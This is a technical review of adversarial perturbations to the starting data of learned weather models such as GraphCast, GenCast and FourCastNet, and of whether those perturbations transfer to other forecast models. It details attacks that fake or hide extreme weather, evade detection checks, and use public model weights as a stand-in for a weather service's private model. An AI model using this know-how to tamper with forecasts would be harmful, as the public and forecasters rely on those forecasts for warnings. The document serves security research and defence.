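# Transfer of adversarial initial conditions across learned and physics-based weather models

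## Weather models, initial conditions and adversarial perturbations

A computer weather forecast starts from an initial condition, also called the analysis, which is a gridded estimate of the atmosphere's temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at one moment. Physics-based models carry that estimate forward in time by solving the equations of atmospheric motion step by step. Learned weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. In both kinds of model, changing the initial condition changes the forecast. With a neural network, finding the small change that would alter the forecast most takes fairly little computation. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to push the forecast towards a wrong result.

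Suppose that such a perturbation makes GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, forecast a heatwave over France in five days' time when no heatwave is coming. The weather service also uses the same altered initial condition to run Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). If they forecast the heatwave too, a forecaster who checks one model against another has little reason to doubt any of them. If they don't, the disagreement is a warning and suggests that the perturbation exploited something peculiar to GraphCast. A perturbation transfers when it keeps its effect in a second model. In this example, GraphCast is the source model, for which the perturbation was computed, and the other two are receiving models.

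### From observations to an analysis

Atmospheric observations are spread unevenly rather than on a regular grid. According to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026), the centre receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to the IFS. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments that detect radiation, and forecasters infer temperature and humidity from it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest.

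Data assimilation combines these observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis. For a single number, this amounts to a weighted average. If the short forecast gives 14 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 17 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, the best estimate is the average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its squared error. The forecast gets four times the weight of the thermometer reading, so the analysis is 14.6 °C.

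ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does the same for the whole atmosphere over a window of several hours. In its textbook form it looks for the state x at the start of the window that minimises

C(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ)).

Here x_b is the short forecast, yᵢ the observations at time i, and xᵢ the state the model reaches at that time when it starts from x. Hᵢ converts a model state into what the instruments would have measured, and B and Rᵢ contain the expected errors of the short forecast and of the observations. The first term penalises departures from the short forecast, and the second departures from the observations. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for global forecast models, ECMWF repeats the procedure every six hours, using observations from the three hours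 on either side.

The analysis is still a best guess. The difference between it and the true state of the atmosphere is called the analysis error. Nobody can compute this error exactly, because nobody knows the true state, but estimates of it help judge whether a perturbation is plausibly small. If a perturbation is smaller than the analysis error, the perturbed initial condition is about as believable as the original judging by size alone, though the perturbation's pattern may still look odd.

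An attacker could alter the observations before assimilation or the finished grid after it. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that readings from a temperature sensor at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport twice jumped to 22 °C in April 2026, on days when users of the betting site Polymarket won money on that reading. Météo-France filed a complaint for tampering, but the cause was still unconfirmed at the time of the report. Assimilation offers some protection against false observations because it gives little weight to readings far from the short forecast, or rejects them in quality checks. Changing the finished grid bypasses that protection.

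One analysis may also supply initial conditions to more than one model. In its material on the 2026 upgrade, ECMWF (2026) lists a single operational analysis as the source for both the physics-based IFS and its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). An altered analysis at ECMWF would therefore reach both models on the same run, even if the attacker was targeting only one.

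### How the models make a forecast

The IFS uses the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics to compute how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change, on a grid of about 9 km with 137 vertical levels. Many processes that matter for weather, especially clouds and radiation, are smaller than a grid cell or too complex to compute directly, so the model uses parameterisations, which are approximate formulas for their combined effect on the larger flow. Even on 64 computer nodes with 128 cores each, a 15-day run takes about 52 minutes, according to Rasp and colleagues.

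Learned models replace the equations with a fitted function, and nearly all of them are trained on the same dataset, ERA5. ERA5 is ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the weather from 1940 to the present, on a 0.25° grid (roughly 30 km). ECMWF produces it by running 4D-Var over historical observations with the version of the IFS that was operational in 2016. The IFS fills the gaps where observations are sparse, so a network trained on ERA5 learns the atmosphere largely as one physics-based model represents it.

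ERA5 also has the advantage of using later observations than a live forecast can. Its assimilation windows last twelve hours, so its analysis for midnight UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with only three hours for the operational analysis. Rasp and colleagues cite a check by GraphCast's developers in which the choice of starting hour, and with it the length of this look-ahead, changed the model's error by up to 5%. An experiment that starts from ERA5 therefore does not quite test a model under operational conditions.

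GraphCast is a graph neural network that maps the gridded values onto a mesh of points covering the globe, passes information along short and long links between those points, and maps the result back to the grid. It takes two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as input. Pangu-Weather adapts the vision transformer, an image-recognition design that divides a picture into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. It treats height as a third dimension of the picture and needs only one input state. It has four separately trained networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and chains them to use as few steps as possible. For example, a 31-hour forecast takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and one of 1.

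FourCastNet, from NVIDIA and its academic partners, is another modified vision transformer. It mixes information between patches using a Fourier transform, which splits the fields into waves. The name covers several quite different models, and the table describes the original. The second version uses waves suited to a sphere. FourCastNet 3 uses a training method that rewards a good spread of possible outcomes and that, according to ECMWF, came from the ensemble version of the AIFS.

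| | IFS (high-resolution) | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FourCastNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Equations of motion with parameterisations | Graph neural network | Vision transformer in three dimensions | Vision transformer with Fourier mixing |
| Input | One analysis | Two states, 6 hours apart | One state | One state |
| Time step | Minutes | 6 hours | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Grid | 0.1° | 0.25° | 0.25° | 0.25° |
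| Vertical levels | 137 | 37 | 13 | A few, 20 variables in all |
| Training data | None | ERA5, 1979–2019 | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5 |
| Time for one forecast | About 50 minutes on a supercomputer | About 1 minute on one chip | Several seconds on one chip | Seconds on one chip |

The differences in the table matter for transfer. A five-day forecast takes twenty applications of GraphCast but five of Pangu-Weather, so a perturbation goes through different calculations in each model. Pangu-Weather also doesn't take values on 24 of GraphCast's 37 levels, or from the earlier of GraphCast's two input states. However, the models share training data and forecast the same atmosphere, which gives some reason to expect them to respond similarly.

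### Learned models in routine use

By late 2026 learned models are part of daily forecasting on both sides of the Atlantic. ECMWF made the single-forecast version of the AIFS operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). The ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts, followed on 1 July 2025, and ECMWF (2025) announced that it would run alongside the IFS. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF put second versions of both into operation, along with a new version of the IFS, and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft.

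The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System into operation in December 2025. NOAA's *Change Log* describes the system as GraphCast, fine-tuned (trained further) with NOAA's own analyses. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, an ensemble version, also built on GraphCast, starts from the initial conditions of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, and a hybrid system pools the two sets of forecasts. An altered initial condition could therefore enter both ensembles.

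The joint upgrade at ECMWF in May 2026 showed how much a learned model can depend on the analysis it starts from. The first ensemble version of the AIFS forecast less well when started from analyses made with the new IFS, so ECMWF had to fine-tune a new version on those analyses and release it on the same day as the new IFS. The analyses had changed in ways absent from the model's training data, although nobody had tampered with them. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents a prototype that does without the analysis and forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of observations. It runs in real time but is not yet an operational product. Such a system has no 4D-Var step to weigh a false observation against a physics-based forecast.

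### Gradients and adversarial perturbations

Let J be one number taken from a forecast, for instance the mean temperature over France on day five. Each value in the initial condition has some influence on J, and the gradient g (or sensitivity) is the list of these influences: how much J changes for a small change in each input value. For a small perturbation δ to the initial condition x₀,

J(x₀ + δ) ≈ J(x₀) + g · δ.

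The term J(x₀) comes from the control forecast, which the same model runs from the unperturbed initial conditions. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, so software can compute g by applying the chain rule backwards from J, through every layer and time step, to x₀. Developers use the same method in training to work out how to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are taken with respect to the input. One backward pass gives the sensitivity to every input value. A physics-based model needs a separate program for this, called an adjoint model, which is linearised around one forecast. ECMWF has one because 4D-Var depends on it.

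Tiny changes can have large effects because the models take so many inputs. A single GraphCast state holds 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or some 235 million in all. As an invented example, suppose that changing any one of these values by one unit moves J by a millionth of a degree. Shifting every value by a hundredth of a unit, each in the direction that raises J, would then raise the forecast temperature by about 2.4 °C. If the same shifts had random signs, they would nearly all cancel, and J would move by less than a thousandth of a degree. Random noise is therefore a poor guide to what a computed perturbation can do. This calculation holds only while the response stays proportional to the change, which becomes less true the longer the forecast runs.

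A targeted attack is designed to produce a particular wrong forecast, such as the heatwave over France or the disappearance of a real storm, while an untargeted attack is designed to produce any large error. Both limit the size of δ so that the altered initial condition still looks normal.

Researchers also use this computation to improve forecasts, by setting J to the forecast's error against what actually happened and looking for the change to the initial condition that lowers it. Most of the measured evidence on transfer between weather models comes from these error-reducing perturbations, but it provides limited information about attacks. A change that improves one model's forecast may correct a real mistake in the analysis, in which case it should also help a second model. That reason to expect transfer doesn't apply to a change computed to produce a false heatwave.

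### What an attacker can see

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Weather forecasting is unusually open. Google DeepMind has published GraphCast's weights, Huawei has published Pangu-Weather's, and ECMWF offers the AIFS software for anyone to run, so white-box access to these models is normal.

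Other models are harder to attack directly. An outsider may lack the weights of a national weather service's private or fine-tuned version. Each full-resolution run of the IFS occupies a supercomputer for most of an hour, which makes it infeasible to search hundreds of millions of input values by trial and error. Transfer would avoid both obstacles. The attacker would compute the perturbation on a public model that runs on one chip, then rely on the perturbation to work in the model that the weather service uses. This approach has often succeeded against image classifiers. The public GraphCast is an obvious stand-in for NOAA's fine-tuned GraphCast. The nearest candidates for the IFS are networks trained on a reconstruction of past weather made with an older version of the IFS.

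### Small differences also grow in the real atmosphere

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that differ slightly drift apart until their weather has little in common. Edward Lorenz described this behaviour in a simple model of convection in 1963. A difference that doubled every two days would be 32 times as large after ten. Weather services account for this growth by running ensembles of forecasts. ECMWF's ensemble consists of a control run and 50 forecasts from slightly perturbed initial conditions, and the spread of the forecasts indicates how uncertain the outcome is. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that mid-latitude weather is predictable up to around 15 days ahead, while forecasts achieve about 10 days in practice. About half of the five-day difference would have to come from better initial conditions.

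A learned model should sometimes respond strongly to a small change, because the atmosphere does. On some days, a slight shift in the wind upstream decides whether a storm forms. The response is a fault if the perturbation grows in a way it would not in the real atmosphere, because it grows too fast, takes the wrong shape, or starts from a pattern that physically should not grow. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a perturbed state, so the nearest available check is to run a physics-based model, such as the IFS, from that state. This check is imperfect because the IFS has errors of its own, for example in its clouds and radiation, and the learned models may have picked up some of them from ERA5.

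## What the published attacks on learned weather models tested

Between December 2024 and May 2026, five research groups described adversarial perturbations for learned weather models. All five used white-box access and succeeded in changing forecasts. None reports running a perturbation in a second weather model, learned or physics-based, so these studies did not directly measure transfer. The closest measurements come from other researchers, who computed error-reducing perturbations for GraphCast and then ran them in Pangu-Weather.

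### False and hidden extremes in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's learned ensemble model. GenCast is a diffusion model that starts each 12-hour step from random noise and removes the noise in 40 passes, guided by the two preceding states of the atmosphere. It produces an ensemble by using different noise for each forecast.

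The randomness also makes GenCast harder to attack. Taking a gradient through all 40 passes requires too much computation, and a perturbation that works with one draw of noise may fail with the next. Imgrund and colleagues therefore computed gradients through a shortened version of the model and judged the result on the median of five forecasts. When they used a cruder approximation, taken from the way GenCast is trained, the attack kept 59% of its effect on wind and only 34% on rain.

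The tests covered 100 sites drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each at a random time in 2022. Each attack altered the initial condition two days earlier to raise the forecast wind, temperature or rainfall there. With the largest perturbation allowed, a noise limit of 0.25%, the forecast wind rose by 30.7 m/s on average, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. A perturbation about a third of that size was enough to push wind and temperature past their thresholds for extreme weather, and less than a fifth was enough for rainfall.

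The same method could hide real events. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Imgrund and colleagues computed a perturbation that lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans, where the storm was due to make landfall, and raised it at a second location. The forecast storm then headed for the second location. The attack targeted only wind, but they tracked the storm by its lowest sea-level pressure, so the model had moved the pressure pattern as well.

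For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. The intermediate forecasts showed the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land, which looks like plausible weather. The result for the European heatwave of 2006 looks much less plausible, because the altered forecast put temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the heatwave's peak.

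### What the 0.25% measures

Imgrund and colleagues limited the added noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the difference between a short forecast and the analysis that follows it. They estimated this error by running GenCast for one step and comparing the result with ERA5. The limit was meant to represent control of a single satellite. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so one satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error on average, and they set the limit well below that. They also required the perturbation of each variable to average zero over the globe.

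The 0.25% is therefore a noise level, not a share of the data. The paper's abstract says that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the method can alter every grid point, and the 0.1% seems to be a noise level too. The limit is also global, so a perturbation concentrated on 1% of the grid points could be ten times as strong there and still satisfy it.

The phrase "increase in noise" leaves some doubt about the actual size. Read literally, it means that the perturbation's standard deviation ε is at most 0.0025 σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the background error. If the total noise may grow by 0.25% instead, the perturbation can be much larger, because independent errors add as squares:

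σ² + ε² = (1.0025 σ)², which gives ε ≈ 0.07 σ.

The paper's detection results fit the second reading better. Imgrund and colleagues applied a chi-square test, which checks whether the data's variance is above normal, and assumed that the defender knows the normal variance exactly. They tested the smallest perturbations that produced an extreme forecast, not those at the full 0.25%. The test detected 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. On the literal reading, these perturbations would typically raise the variance by less than one part in a million. A test on some five million values could hardly detect so small an increase, let alone detect wind attacks fifteen times as often as rain attacks.

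On either reading, the perturbation is far smaller than the background error, and a forecaster would have no reason to reject it based on size alone. The test did catch over 95% of attacks in five of six trials with two older attack methods, which needed more noise for the same effect. Imgrund and colleagues also note that their attack doesn't enforce physical relations between variables, so a check for physical consistency might do better than a check on variance.

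Despite the paper's title, the attack changes the finished analysis rather than the observations. Someone who controlled one satellite would still have to get the perturbation through data assimilation, and the experiments don't test that step or transfer between models. Imgrund and colleagues point out that trial and error against a live system would be too slow, since 1,000 attempts at one per 12-hour step would take 500 days. They suggest that an attacker without the weights could train an imitation of the model on its published forecasts and compute the perturbation on the imitation. They also discuss checking forecasts against a physics-based model, but they tested neither idea.

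### Attacks on FourCastNet and a regional model

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran the simplest experiment, an untargeted attack, in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* They used gradients to shift every input value of FourCastNet by 0.05, which they describe as roughly 5%, in whichever direction increased the forecast's error. For comparison, they also shifted every value by the same amount in a random direction. The random shifts left the wind forecast looking normal, while the attack filled it with false patterns and raised the error. The paper shows the weather results only as plots, so it is hard to say how much more error the attack caused than the random shifts.

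In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet with WAAPO, a method that perturbs the initial conditions to push the 24-hour forecast towards the conditions expected at 120 hours. Without restrictions, the attack brought the temperature forecast closer to that false target than to the real temperatures at 24 hours. To make the tampering less obvious, they then limited the perturbation to chosen variables or one region, and penalised extreme values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points.

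Altering only the temperature two metres above the ground worked about as well as the unrestricted attack. Altering it only over South America changed the forecast there, but the temperatures didn't match the target pattern. Arif and colleagues suspect that FourCastNet mixes information across the map and so dilutes a local change.

They report the two restricted perturbations as 0.565 and 0.105 times the size of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. This makes the perturbations look smaller than they are, because the noise covers all 20 variables everywhere, while the attack changes only one variable and, in the South American case, only about 6% of the map. Per altered value, the perturbations are about 0.8 and 0.6, or at least roughly twice the noise. If these are FourCastNet's standardised units, in which 1 means one standard deviation, the typical change to surface temperature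 would be between 12 and 16 °C. No plausible analysis error is that large over a whole continent, so the attack would be far from stealthy to a weather service.

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, attacked two smaller models. One, CLCRN, forecasts one variable at a time over North America on a 1° grid. The other was a version of FourCastNet that they had retrained to forecast a single variable on a global grid with points more than 600 km apart at the equator. FABLE splits the input into broad patterns and fine detail, then favours changes to the detail, where they disturb the natural patterns less. In the temperature tests, they aimed to shift the forecast by 9 to 10 °C at a chosen place and leave the rest of the map unchanged.

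The results varied by model and variable. For North American temperature, FABLE came about as close to the target as the best older method and disturbed the rest of the forecast less. In FourCastNet, FABLE missed the target temperature by almost five times as much as the best older method, though it changed the input less than half as much. For North American rainfall, it came no closer to the target than random noise did, and no other method did much better.

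FABLE's formal limit lets any single value change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, which is more than 50 °C for global surface temperature, but the average change appears to have been about 0.2 °C. Deng and colleagues also tried three standard methods for spotting unusual data. The most sensitive one flagged 95% of FABLE's altered inputs, but about a third of everything it flagged was unaltered.

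Deng and colleagues attacked two models but computed separate perturbations for each, so their study provides no evidence on transfer. A perturbation made for one model would not fit the other's input, since CLCRN takes daily maps of North America and the retrained FourCastNet takes six-hourly maps of the globe. Deng and colleagues leave both black-box attacks and transfer to later work, and Arif and colleagues do the same with attacks on GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

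### Cyclone tracks in GraphCast

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) tried to generate realistic forecasts of intense tropical cyclones that never happened, as a way to study rare storms. They report in their abstract for the European Geosciences Union's May 2026 meeting that standard attacks on GraphCast, at its full 0.25° resolution, controlled the storms' tracks effectively. But temperature, wind and pressure-surface height changed less sharply across the storms than they should, and the attack worsened GraphCast's existing tendency to blur small features.

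The same thing happened with a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned to preserve small features. The abstract doesn't report running one version's perturbation in the other, which would have been an easy first test of transfer, and it gives no perturbation sizes.

These blurred storms contrast with the plausible weakening of Cyclone Amphan in GenCast. Resolution may explain some of the difference. Many of the flaws that Froelich and Engelke describe would be hard to see on the 1° grid that Imgrund and colleagues used, where points are four times as far apart.

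### Why success in one model leaves the cause open

Let M(x₀) be a learned model's forecast from the original initial condition, and A(x₀) what the real atmosphere would do from the same state. An attack study measures

M(x₀ + δ) − M(x₀)

and finds that it is large. A large response is a fault in the model only if it differs from

A(x₀ + δ) − A(x₀),

the real atmosphere's response to the same perturbation. If the two agree, a perfect model would give the same misleading forecast. An experiment that runs only M can't show whether they do.

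Comparing the perturbed forecast with ERA5 can't show whether the model responded wrongly to the perturbation, because ERA5 records what followed the real initial condition. A perfect model that started from the wrong state would also score badly. Showing that random noise of the same size has little effect doesn't answer the question either, because random changes would largely cancel in the real atmosphere too. Zhang and colleagues contrast FourCastNet's weakness with classical algorithms, in which they say small input changes usually have acceptable effects. But they didn't run a physics-based weather model from the perturbed state, so for weather this remains an assumption.

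The same paper does make the right comparison for chemistry. It moves the atoms of methane molecules by about 1% and gives the altered positions to both a neural network and VASP, the physics code that produced the network's training data. VASP recalculates the correct energy and forces for the altered molecule, so any gap between the two is the network's error. The gap is large, especially for the gradient attack. The IFS could serve the same purpose for weather, though it is a less reliable reference for the atmosphere than VASP is for methane.

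Some of the attacked forecasts look like model faults. It seems very unlikely that any tiny change to the atmosphere could turn a record heatwave into 5 °C weather within two and a half days. A rise of 24.6 °C in a tropical city would bring it close to the highest temperatures ever recorded anywhere. But these are the most extreme results, and smaller false extremes could reflect the atmosphere's real sensitivity to small changes. A plausible-looking forecast doesn't prove that the sensitivity is real, because a network trained on decades of real weather tends to produce realistic sequences whether or not the atmosphere would follow them from that starting point.

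| Study and source model | Size of perturbation | Result in the source model | Second weather model tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: FourCastNet | 0.05 on every input value | False wind patterns and larger errors; random changes of equal size did little | No |
| Imgrund and colleagues: GenCast | Added noise of up to 0.25%, relative to the background error's standard deviation | Mean rises of up to 30.7 m/s, 24.6 °C and 221 mm; three real events hidden or moved | No |
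| Arif and colleagues: FourCastNet | 0.565 (temperature only) and 0.105 (South America only) of random noise spread over all 20 variables | Temperature forecast moved towards a false target; the regional attack missed the target pattern | No |
| Deng and colleagues: CLCRN and a retrained, coarse FourCastNet | At most 2.5 standard deviations per value | Temperature moved close to the target at chosen places; rainfall no closer than with random noise | No; separate perturbations for each model |
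| Froelich and Engelke: two versions of GraphCast | Not stated | Cyclone tracks controlled, but storms blurred and unrealistic | None reported |

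## How a perturbation is moved to another model and how transfer is measured

None of the five attack studies ran a perturbation in a second weather model, but at least two other groups have. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, computed error-reducing perturbations for GraphCast and ran them in Pangu-Weather. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, computed perturbations that remove heavy rain from GenCast's forecasts and ran them in GraphCast. Ueyama and colleagues were studying whether people could one day weaken real storms, but one of their two methods was the attack of Imgrund and colleagues. Their results are therefore more direct evidence on adversarial transfer than Vonich and Hakim's.

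A perturbation computed for one model can rarely be used in another without conversion. Conversion loses part of the perturbation, and this loss can be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

### From GraphCast to Pangu-Weather

Vonich and Hakim used a smaller version of GraphCast, with a 1° grid and 13 levels. Its input is two states six hours apart, each with 83 fields: six variables on every level, four at or near the surface, and precipitation. Starting from ERA5, they adjusted both states until the forecast came as close as possible to what happened. The perturbation is the difference between the adjusted states and ERA5.

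Pangu-Weather takes a single state on a 0.25° grid, with the same 13 levels and four surface variables but without vertical velocity or precipitation. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) describes the conversion in detail. The counts in the table follow from the grids.

| Step | What remains | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
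| Perturbation for GraphCast | 83 fields at two times | 10.8 million |
| Drop vertical velocity and precipitation | 69 fields at two times | 9.0 million |
| Drop the earlier input time | 69 fields at one time | 4.5 million |
| Interpolate to 0.25° | 69 fields at one time | 71.6 million, all computed from the same 4.5 million |

Vertical velocity matters most where air rises and sinks over large areas. On average, Vonich and Hakim's perturbations strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Pangu-Weather receives the matching changes in horizontal wind, temperature and humidity, but not the change in vertical motion.

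Dropping the earlier state probably removes more of the perturbation's effect, because GraphCast can use the difference between its two inputs as a trend. Suppose a perturbation lowers the temperature somewhere by 0.1 °C in the earlier state and raises it by 0.1 °C in the later one. GraphCast then starts from air that is 0.1 °C too warm and appears to be warming by an extra 0.2 °C every six hours. Pangu-Weather starts with the same 0.1 °C error but no false trend.

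Vonich and Hakim interpolate each field from the 1° grid to the 0.25° grid by writing it as a sum of waves on the sphere, setting the waves too short for the 1° grid to zero, and evaluating the sum at the 0.25° points. The interpolated fields lack the narrow fronts and coastal contrasts of a real 0.25° analysis, so Pangu-Weather starts from a smoother atmosphere than those it was trained on. To keep the comparison fair, Vonich and Hakim start the control forecast from the unperturbed 1° ERA5 state, interpolated in the same way.

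Another option is to interpolate only the perturbation and add it to the receiving model's own 0.25° analysis, which keeps the fine detail. Interpolation is linear, so the same perturbation arrives either way:

I(x₀ + δ) − I(x₀) = I(δ),

where I stands for the interpolation. The second option is closer to what would happen at a weather service, whose analysis already suits its own model.

With either option, the control must start from the same analysis as the perturbed run. *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* (2023) reports that Pangu-Weather generally made better forecasts from ERA5 than from the operational analyses of three other forecasting systems. If the control started from one of those analyses and the perturbed run from ERA5, their forecasts would differ because of the starting analysis as well as the perturbation.

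The last step is to run both forecasts and compare them. For this, Vonich and Hakim used only Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network.

### What changes with a physics-based receiver

Neither group has tried its perturbations in a physics-based model, and both name this as a next step. Converting them for the IFS would be harder because it has 137 levels, and the perturbation would need values between GraphCast's 13.

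A perturbation's wind and pressure also need to be in balance. Away from the equator, large-scale wind and pressure are tied together because the force from high to low pressure nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation on the moving air. At 45° latitude, a pressure surface that slopes by 10 m over 500 km goes with a wind of about 2 m/s along the slope's contours. If a perturbation adds the slope without the wind, the mismatch spreads out as gravity waves, the fastest of which travel at about 300 m/s, and part of the perturbation is gone within hours. The pressure change mostly disperses when the pattern is small, while for broad patterns the wind mostly adjusts to the pressure.

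Ueyama and colleagues give this as a reason why their perturbations might decay quickly in a physics-based model. Perturbations from learned models may well be out of balance. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) cites an analysis by Bonavita, who found that several learned models have the wrong amount of energy at different scales and argued that they don't fully represent balance. The perturbations may also contain fine noise. In their second paper, Vonich and Hakim explain that GraphCast can damp such noise in its first step, so the search for the best perturbation does little to remove it. They added a penalty on roughness to suppress the noise.

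Losing part of a false signal this way helps protect a weather service, but also makes it harder to tell whether the two models respond to the same weather patterns. Measuring what is left of the perturbation after the first 6 to 12 hours would help separate the effect of this loss from a difference in how the models respond.

If the attacker altered observations, data assimilation may remove more of the signal before the forecast starts. In the thermometer example from the first section, the short forecast had four times the weight of the observation. If both are 14 °C and an attacker adds 3 °C to the observation, the analysis rises by 0.6 °C. Many false observations that agree with one another would change the analysis more. The matrix B in 4D-Var also spreads the effect of each observation to nearby points and related variables, largely in balanced proportions, so the remaining signal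 may set off fewer gravity waves than a raw perturbation. If an attacker changes the finished analysis instead, the next analysis will pull the model back towards the real observations.

### The transfer ratio for a small perturbation

For small perturbations, the gradients of the two models determine how much transfers. Let J be the same forecast quantity in both models, such as the mean temperature over France on day five, with gradient g_A in the source model and g_B in the receiving model. Both gradients are with respect to the perturbation on the source model's grid, so g_B includes the conversion to the receiving model and is zero for every value the conversion drops. The variables must also be scaled, usually by their standard deviations, so that the length of a gradient doesn't depend on the choice of units.

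For a perturbation of size e, the most effective direction in the source model is along its own gradient:

δ = e g_A / |g_A|.

The forecasts then change by

ΔJ_A ≈ g_A · δ = e |g_A|,

ΔJ_B ≈ g_B · δ = e |g_B| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The transfer ratio is therefore

ΔJ_B / ΔJ_A ≈ cos θ × |g_B| / |g_A|.

For example, if |g_A| = 10, |g_B| = 8, e = 0.5 and cos θ = 0.3, the source forecast changes by 5 °C and the receiving forecast by 1.2 °C, a transfer ratio of 24%.

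The conversion alone limits the cosine, because only 4.5 million of GraphCast's 10.8 million values reach Pangu-Weather. If GraphCast's sensitivity were spread evenly over all its values, the cosine could be at most √(4.5/10.8), or about 0.64, even if the two models agreed perfectly on everything they share.

The ratio also depends on which model is the source. In the same example, a perturbation computed for the second model would change its own forecast by 4 °C and the first model's by 1.5 °C, a ratio of 37.5%. The angle is the same, but the first model is more sensitive. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) cites a similar earlier finding for classifiers, where success rates changed when the two models swapped roles.

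The difference between the two directions of transfer can be larger still. Chen, Zhan and colleagues trained four networks on a simulation of fluid heated from below and compared each network's sensitivities with those from an adjoint model of the same simulation (*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, 2026). The average cosine between the network's gradient and the adjoint's was about 0.8 for the best network and about 0.3 for the worst two. For those two, the average difference between the gradients was close to twice the length of the adjoint's gradient. By the law of cosines, the networks' gradients must have been roughly twice as long as the adjoint's. A perturbation computed on one of these networks would then have a transfer ratio of about 15% in the simulation, while one computed with the adjoint would have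 a ratio of about 60% in the network. This is a rough calculation from averages, in a system much simpler than the atmosphere.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar result for classifiers, but divides the effect of the transferred attack by that of a direct attack on the receiving model. In the example above, a direct attack of the same size would change the receiving forecast by 4 °C, so the transferred attack achieves 30% of that, equal to the cosine. Their ratio measures how much effect an attacker loses by not having the receiving model's weights, whereas the transfer ratio used here measures how similarly a forecaster would see two models react.

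The formula also assumes that the attacker limits the overall length of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues instead changed every input value of FourCastNet by the same amount. In that case only the sign of each sensitivity determines the perturbation, and the ratio becomes

(sign(g_A) · g_B) / Σᵢ |g_A,i|.

### Weak transfer compared with chance

A ratio of 24% would be very unlikely by chance. In a space of 10.8 million dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of around 0.0002. A random step of the same size would typically change the receiving forecast in the example by less than 0.001 °C.

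That comparison makes the transfer look more impressive than it is, because the input values don't vary independently. Temperatures at neighbouring points rise and fall together, and the models quickly smooth away much of the finest detail. The number of directions that matter is therefore far smaller than 10.8 million, though nobody knows the exact number. If there were 100 independent patterns, the typical cosine would be about 0.07, and about one random perturbation in twenty would have a cosine beyond 0.2 in either direction. A cosine of 0.3 would still be unusual, but much less so than if all 10.8 million values varied independently.

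### Where the formula fails

The formula works only while each forecast changes in proportion to the perturbation. In their convection experiment, Chen and colleagues found that proportionality was a good approximation for most of the perturbation sizes they tried and became noticeably inaccurate only at the largest. In weather models, the approximation also gets worse as the forecast gets longer.

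Experiments also build perturbations in many small steps, computing a new gradient at each one. Vonich and Hakim began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time, taking 100 steps at each length below ten days. Their search minimizes error, and the gradient approaches zero near the minimum, so the final gradient is a poor guide to the perturbation's total effect. An attack instead usually continues until the perturbation reaches its size limit.

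Under the formula, doubling the perturbation doubles both effects and leaves the ratio unchanged. In practice the ratio can change and even switch sign. Vonich and Hakim found that continued optimisation on GraphCast can eventually make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse while GraphCast's keep improving. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports a related result for classifiers, where transfer depended on how similar the two models' gradients were and on how smooth the source model was, meaning how little its gradient changed from one point to the next.

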